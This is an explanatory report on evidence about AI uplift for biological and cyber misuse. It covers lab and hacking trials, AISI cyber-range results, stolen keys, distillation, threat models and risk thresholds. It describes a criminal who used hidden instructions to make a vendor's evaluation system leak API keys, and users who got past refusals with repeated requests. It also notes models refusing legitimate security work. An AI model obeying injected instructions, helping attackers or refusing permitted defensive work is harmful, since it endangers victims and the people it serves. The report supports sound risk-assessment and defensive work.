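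AI often made mistakes that these beginners couldn't correct. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but frequently made errors in work with genetic sequences. Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

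Earlier laboratory trials were far too small to settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes the pilot's results as leaning towards uplift from AI, and also lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift.

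### Biology on a computer

Trials in which people write answers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87, where 1 would mean no uplift). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

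The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The comparison between novices also has weaknesses, because ten participants without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random.

Anthropic has also tested how much its models help people plan how to acquire biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that in a controlled trial in 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, while those using the weaker Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues write that the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give that model stricter protections.

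Model quality and safeguards don't explain why the computer trials found so much more uplift than Active Site did. Both Active Site and Zhang and colleagues used models from around the middle of 2025. Active Site found little uplift even with the filters off. Zhang and colleagues left the normal safeguards on, and 89.6% of their participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

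The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. In a test, a person who copies a correct answer from a model gets full marks without understanding it, and models working alone often did better than novices using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells, notice that they look unhealthy and work out why. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a test can also ruin weeks of laboratory work. In addition, one trial measured accuracy on questions and the other measured completion of tasks, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not estimates of the same quantity.

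Both results can be right, because AI greatly improved beginners' written work on biology but only modestly improved their laboratory work. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so its success rates are not an estimate of how many beginners could make a weapon.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI helps experts first and that help matters more for the worst risks. This is a strong argument, since experts can spot a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills the novices lacked. The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases had laboratories and training. A 2024 Anthropic trial found no significant uplift for 30 experts using Claude 3, but that model is now very old.

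Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst the strongest models could do. Newer models make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and people have had more practice using AI. The practical obstacles will probably shrink more slowly, unless AI can watch through a camera and guide someone's hands, or laboratories automate more of the work.

### Hacking

In hacking, a model can carry out the practical work itself, but the main trial took place just before this became widely possible. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues from the research institute RAND tested 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. They gave half of the participants access to leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three practice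 attacks, each with several steps.

AI made no statistically significant difference to most results. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference was also not statistically significant.

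AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave the novices basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. The safeguards were on, and half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests, so the safeguards slowed people down but did not reliably stop them.

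RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models on the same challenges. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave them simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a program stopped responding.

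The researchers operated the agents themselves, so this was not another randomised trial. But almost nobody could complete the harder attacks in 2025, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work, so the change is too large to attribute to luck. The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. Their practice systems had no defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, so the results do not show that a novice could break into a well-protected company.

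Practice challenges provide a target with a known weakness and a clear goal, but a would-be criminal has to find a target, avoid getting caught and turn the break-in into money. Agents may help much less with those tasks, which could explain why beginners on criminal forums were still complaining in mid-2026 that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI. Some of these beginners may also have been using free chatbots instead of agents.

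The evidence on whether AI helps skilled hackers more than unskilled ones is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams gained the most and less skilled teams did worse, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. But the comparison was not randomized, so the AI-assisted teams may have differed from the others in many ways. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in showing that companies still need skilled staff.

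*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested professionals and AI agents on a live organisation's network. One agent system performed well compared with the professionals and cost much less. However, the study had too few participants for meaningful significance tests, and the organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. It also compared professionals against agents, so it did not measure how much AI would have helped the professionals. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did not measure how much AI helped its participants either, because all 41 of them had an AI assistant.

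A trial of novices using the latest agents might find a very large uplift but would reveal little about the novices. If an agent needs only a target and a sentence of instructions, the result depends mostly on what the agent can do, whether its safeguards block the request, and whether the novice can get access to it.

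## What the strongest models can do and who can get them

By December 2026, the strongest AI models could take over a well-protected practice network without human help, typically for a few hundred dollars or less. Most criminals could not yet use those models this way, because developers restrict what the public can do with them. But models that anyone can download were only months behind, and some attackers were stealing access to the restricted models. Defenders have the same technology and sometimes get it first, but they have to fix their systems before attackers get to them.

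### Results from cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising and testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds ranges out of simulated computers, services and security controls. A model gets a goal and has to plan the attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. Short puzzles can test each skill separately, but only a long exercise tests whether the model can combine them.

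AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an AI model completed The Last Ones for the first time. This cyber range simulates the takeover of a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

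AISI had deliberately left a weak route through that network. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run. The table also includes results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* for a later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.

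| Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (company network, stronger defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
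| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably higher than 78%. The twelve runs are strong evidence that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy, but because they were all on that network, they are much weaker evidence about how often it would beat other well-protected networks.

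Other tests found rapid progress too. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and that its estimate three months earlier had been every eight months. At the newer rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with less than three times at the older rate.

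The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60%.

### How the test conditions affect what we can infer

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models, so the success rates measure what the models can do, and a member of the public would get much less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards.

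The results better indicate what a government, a dishonest employee of the developer or someone who stole the model could do. They also matter for loss of control, because a safeguard that blocks users' harmful requests may do little to restrain a misaligned model that attacks without being asked.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given such a team time to notice the intruder and cut it off, so the success rate would probably be lower against a company with good security staff. This difference matters less for the many smaller organisations that have nobody watching at night.

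A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. Attackers can get in by other means, such as buying stolen passwords or sending phishing emails. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

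Some other differences between the test and a real network could make the real one easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker's agent would normally have. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a test can show that a model is able to do something but not the most it could do.

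Many real targets are also less secure than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as trying passwords or keys left exposed. An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit may not need a model that can break into a hardened network.

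The low cost also means that criminals can afford to fail often. If attempts on real companies cost $168 each and only one in a hundred succeeded, each successful break-in would cost $16,800, whereas the extortionist whom Anthropic caught in August 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim. This calculation assumes that the criminal can get a model of this quality without its safeguards, which is currently the main obstacle.

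### Locating people and developing weapons

Hacking is one of several abilities that used to require scarce experts. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of whether models can identify and locate people, and whether they can write software that guides weapons. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time has done more than secrecy to protect people from this kind of targeting.

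In one test, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person, using invented posts from two fictional protest movements. A typical set of posts was 37,000 words long, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview gave its complete assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic warns that the invented posts were repetitive and unnatural, so real accounts might be harder or easier to match.

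Models also had to guess, without any tools, where photographs were taken. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 kilometres of the correct location, and nearly a quarter were within one kilometre. Champion players of GeoGuessr, an online game about identifying places, had a median error of 151 kilometres in an earlier study. The comparison is rough, because the players saw different pictures and could move around the scene.

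An error of 37 kilometres is too large to locate someone's home, but it may identify the city, and a spy can combine it with other clues. In a test of finding people's homes from a week of old tweets, at least one of six models got within a kilometre for 8% of users. Most of those users had mentioned a specific place, such as a university hall, and Anthropic considers 17% of these close results mostly lucky guesses. The results fit the surveillance cases described earlier, where AI mainly saved analysts' labour.

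In the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone and revised it when it failed. With software from the best model, Opus 5, the drone hit its target in 80% of launches in the easiest setting but only 20% across all nine settings. No model could consistently succeed in the hardest settings, where the target hid or tried to escape.

A simulation cannot show whether a weapon would work on a battlefield, so Anthropic treats the tests mainly as a measure of how fast models are improving. The evidence no longer comes only from writing code. In Anthropic's Drone-Bench, which it worked on with the company Andon Labs, models fly a drone to find and follow something.

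### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers can run open-weight models unsupervised, so it matters how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI estimates this lag by finding the older closed model whose results an open-weight model matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had been six to ten months.

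The leading open-weight model in the July tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it used fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

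OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. That is an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026. The lag also differs between abilities. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as the best closed models at linking accounts in Anthropic's easier tests, but hit its target in under 2% of simulated drone launches.

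Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on the ranges, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

These low prices already seem to matter to criminals. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC links the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorized access to a model's API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

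### Stolen keys and unauthorised resellers

A company that uses a closed model gets an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in published code or apps, where thieves look for them. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks that are billed to the customer and appear to come from them. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

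Resellers sell access to people who don't want to steal keys, or who live in countries where the developer offers no service. When the developer blocks a stolen key or fake account, the resellers switch to another. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers had also automated account creation to exploit free trials.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

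A stolen key usually gives its holder only the access that the customer had. The model still refuses some requests, and the developer can still detect the misuse and cancel the key. Keys with special permissions are therefore more valuable, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through companies that test them or have trusted access. Programmes that give defenders models with fewer safeguards could also become targets.

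### The search for an unreleased model

A Russian-speaking criminal that Anthropic labels GTG-50020 sought this kind of access. The operator had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. After stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim, the operator tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale.

The operator then turned to the AI industry, targeting a vendor's automated system for evaluating software. The operator fed the system hidden instructions that made it reveal its secrets, including the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. The operator immediately used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated organisations.

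From the same servers, the operator attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating the successful method with small changes. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The operator tried more than a dozen approaches. Anthropic reports that all failed and that its systems were never compromised, but does not say how many of the thirty companies lost keys or data.

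The case is good evidence that criminals want the strongest models enough to attack companies connected to their developers. It is weaker evidence that the developers are secure, because Anthropic can describe only the attempts it discovered, and a state intelligence service could probably devote far more people and time to an attack.

Stealing a model's weights would be worse than getting access to it through a key, because the developer would have no more control over the stolen copy than over an open-weight model. The thief would still need enough computing power to run it. None of Anthropic's September cases involved stolen weights. But Zero Energy simulated a company doing sensitive commercial research, as AI developers do. As models get better at breaking into such companies, attackers may be able to use one model to steal a better one.

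### Copying a model through its answers

People can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's network, by training another, usually smaller, model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, in which competitors use fake accounts to collect answers on a huge scale.

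Anthropic has attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers since its first disclosure in February 2026. It links Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and Moonshot to more than 23 million. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly collected almost 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

The original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic also found in its own research that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of the copied answers concern those subjects. A plausible reason is that better general reasoning improves performance in nearly every field. If so, a developer can't stop dangerous abilities from spreading just by filtering out answers about dangerous topics.

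Safeguards still had some effect. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. The biology platform described earlier also sent requests to more permissive models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use.

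These are accusations by a competitor with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and outsiders cannot check the traffic. It is also hard to tell how much distillation narrows the gap between open and closed models. Anthropic's figures for Zhipu, for example, cover June and July 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, so most of that copying probably came too late to explain how well the model did in AISI's tests.

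### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and a system called CodeMender to fix them automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks language models are especially good at finding places where a program works as written but trusts something it shouldn't. Older scanning tools tend to miss these mistakes because they mostly look for crashes and known patterns.

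The number of software flaws that developers fix has risen sharply. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Officials had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit flaws. Google's count of zero-days used by attackers doubled in August but was still small compared with the number of flaws developers were fixing.

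Some defenders also get stronger tools than the public. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted security staff a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many security staff had complained that the leading models refused to help them, because testing a company's defences can look like attacking the company. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, early access gives defenders about that long to prepare.

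But a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Each update also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, and the exploit_agent system that Google found was built to use such clues. If an attacker's agent can produce an exploit in a day and a hospital takes two weeks to install the update, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. Finding flaws faster could make this worse for a while, because each organisation would have more updates to test and install.

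Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a victim's computer. If an agent makes a mistake while changing a hospital's systems, the hospital might have to cancel operations, so its managers have good reason to want a person to approve each change.

The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This supports Chismon's view, but the total number of attacks may have risen less, because some attackers may have added AI to attacks they would have made anyway. The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. Criminals in the autumn of 2026 were apparently not yet doing original research like the Astra models' work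 on Zero Energy.

A week later the NCSC responded to that result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice is to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours. A large software company can probably do this, and may end up safer than it was before AI because its developers will have removed flaws that attackers could otherwise have used for years. A small council with one technician and equipment its manufacturer no longer updates will find it much harder, and is likely to lose more from AI than it gains.

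## How cases become threat models and risk estimates

A threat model describes who might attack, the steps they would take, their chance of success and the damage they would do. Researchers use these models to estimate how a new AI ability would change the harm attackers do, which neither a case report nor a test score can show. AI developers use simpler versions to decide when a model needs stronger protections. The estimates so far are rough and depend heavily on expert guesses, but making them at least shows which missing facts matter most.

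### Building a threat model

The example below is an invented ransomware gang.

| Part of the model | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Five criminals with ordinary hacking skills |
| Goal | Ransom payments from small businesses |
| Attack path | Get in through an old software flaw, spread through the network, copy and lock the files, demand money |
| Bottleneck | Spreading through the network, which only one member knows how to do |
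| AI's effect on the bottleneck | Agents do this work on several networks at once |
| Defence | Faster updates, staff who watch for intruders, backups |
| Damage | Ransoms, repairs and lost business |

A bottleneck is a stage that requires a lot of the attacker's time, money or skill. If this gang already has more ways in than it can use, AI that finds more will hardly help. An agent that can spread through a network would help a great deal, because four of the five members could then do work that previously only the fifth could do.

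*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built threat models from real cases. The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of ordinary break-ins, and picked seven common types of attack, such as phishing and zero-day attacks. To find the bottlenecks, they studied timelines of past attacks and asked experts how many resources each stage had required. They then chose tests of whether a model could reduce the resources needed at the bottlenecks.

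They worried most that AI would sharply lower the cost of attacks. They proposed tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries, and updating the basket as attackers change their methods. If the basket gets cheaper, more people can afford to attack, even if AI makes no new kinds of attack possible.

The model the researchers tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 hacking challenges. That score is now out of date, but a later case supports one of their conclusions. They found that testers paid a lot of attention to exploiting software flaws and too little to scouting, avoiding detection and staying inside a network. In 2026, the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report used agents to rebuild malware whenever security products detected it, which is the kind of work the usual tests overlooked.

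### Why the bottleneck matters most

If every step of an attack has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose an attack has five steps. Four succeed 90% of the time and the fifth, the bottleneck, only 10% of the time:

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6%*

AI that made the four easy steps perfect would raise the overall chance of success only to 10%. AI that raised the hardest step from 10% to 50% and left the others unchanged would raise it to about 33%. A model's average score across all five skills could therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

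Some steps offer a choice. An attacker who can get in either by phishing or through a software flaw needs only one of them to work. If phishing works 20% of the time, the flaw works 30% of the time and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is:

*1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.44, or 44%*

A company that stopped all phishing would still face a 30% chance of a break-in.

Once AI removes one bottleneck, another step limits the attacker. A gang that can break into ten times as many companies still has to negotiate with them and launder the money, so ten times as many break-ins may bring in much less than ten times the money.

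### From a threat model to an expected loss

The research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators turned nine threat models into estimates of annual losses for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their basic formula has four terms:

*expected annual loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success*

The following numbers are invented. At first, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. AI then lets them make twice as many attempts and succeed more often. Better defences later bring the success rate back down.

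| Situation | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Successful attacks | Expected loss at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 5% | 100 | $100 million |
| With AI | 40 | 7.5% | 300 | $300 million |
| With AI and better defences | 40 | 5% | 200 | $200 million |

AI adds $200 million to the expected loss before the defenders respond and $100 million afterwards. The success rate in the last row is 5% both with and without AI, so that rate alone does not show AI's effect.

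Case reports are most informative about attempts, because a developer can use its logs to count the organisations an operator targeted. Some reports also give success rates, but these vary widely. The activist in Anthropic's September cases broke into a third of 42 targets, while the Chinese espionage group of 2025 broke into only a few of about thirty. Averaging the two would not give the rate for attackers in general, because investigators publish the cases they find most notable.

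The reports contain much less information about damage. For example, we know what the extortionist of August 2025 demanded, but not whether anyone paid. The number of groups is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what share of attackers the developers catch. We also need a value for each of the four terms in a world without AI, and the cases don't provide those values.

### The loss that rarely happens

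An average of $1 million per successful attack can include very different losses. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack in 2025, according to Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026). Constantin also describes an attack on Poland's energy grid that December, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service. It failed, but could have cut off power to 500,000 people. Constantin doesn't mention AI in either case, but both show how much one attack can add to a year's losses, or could have added if it had succeeded.

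Suppose one in every 1,000 successful attacks in the invented example also causes a failure that costs $10 billion. With 100 successes a year, this adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss, ten times as much as all the ordinary damage. Yet the chance of seeing no such failure is about 90% in a given year and 61% over five years. An estimate based on five years of case reports would probably leave out most of the risk.

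AI could also change the one-in-1,000 figure by helping attackers reach more important systems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model and holds the damage per success constant in its main calculations. This sensibly keeps the model simple, but it leaves out changes in damage per success, which matter most for arguments about catastrophe.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

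When data is unavailable, researchers ask experts for estimates, as the nuclear industry does for accidents that have rarely or never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure SaferAI used. For each number, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. The resulting ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

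Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone could require 50 estimates from each expert. For instance, they had to judge how many more criminals would attempt such attacks if AI could solve a particular hacking puzzle. One expert's answer was only a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

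For the other scenarios, the researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts closely matched the people on probabilities, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The people's estimates of how much AI would increase total losses were much higher, in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

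A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses. The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected losses would rise considerably further if AI could solve every task in the researchers' two sets of hacking tests. Models that can take over a well-protected practice network are probably closer to that level than to the AI of late 2025.

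Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, though the Chinese spies whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 evidently expected it to help them. Part of the fall also seems to be an artifact of the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for a world without AI, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

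The simulated experts thought attackers would lack infrastructure and fear getting caught, so more attempts per attacker were never the main reason for a rise in estimated losses. The 2026 cases suggest this view was too conservative, because agents let several operators work on many victims at once.

A few very high estimates from the human experts pulled the average above the range that contained the middle half of the results. Replacing one or two of the nine panelists could easily have changed the answer. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and publish them mainly so that other experts can say which ones they dispute. Few rival estimates exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists SaferAI's papers among a small number of foundational publications in the field.

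Even without AI, total losses from cybercrime are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI raised losses by 10%, the increase would be $50 billion using the global estimate and less than $2 billion using the FBI figure.

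### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold turns a threat model into a rule. The developer decides in advance which bottleneck would be dangerous to remove, tests whether a new model can remove it, and adds protections if it can.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two such levels for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

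OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks their success on its Zero Energy range supports that rating. The result doesn't perfectly match OpenAI's definition of Critical because of the test conditions described earlier, but it would be strange to wait for a break-in at a real power company before applying the rating.

Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 depends on harm instead. A model crosses it if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google's threshold, for instance if very few attackers could access it.

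Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm by a factor for access, which depends on how the developer releases the AI model. The factor is 1 for public release through an API, less than 1 for release to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If the factor for vetted customers is 0.1, a model that would add $2 billion in losses through a public API would add $200 million. All the inputs in their risk model for hacking are their own illustrative guesses, and they consider the evidence on release conditions the weakest part.

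Some developers have put numbers in their thresholds. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic chose a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks, and Meta referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Magic's figure measures a bottleneck for attackers and xAI's measures the final damage, so determining which company is stricter requires a threat model that links the cost of attacks to the damage they cause.

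### Thresholds in biology

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The levels distinguish novices from experts because a novice lacks laboratory skill, while an expert may lack only an idea or a design.

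Developers have had to apply such thresholds without knowing whether a model has crossed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The laboratory trial described earlier has since found that models of that period gave novices little benefit, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. The precaution still seems reasonable, because leaving out necessary safeguards could be much worse than adding unnecessary ones.

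Anterola and colleagues tried to express the biology thresholds as expected harm and found the evidence too thin to support a number. The formula multiplies a tiny, unknown probability by an enormous loss. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths are then 1,000 a year or 10 a year, and no record of past attacks can show which estimate is closer.

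### Criticism of developers that set their own thresholds

Anterola and colleagues object that developers have chosen their thresholds ad hoc and given little justification for them. Many companies also rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If one company adopts a vague rule, its competitors face pressure to loosen theirs, and all can still claim to meet similar safety commitments.

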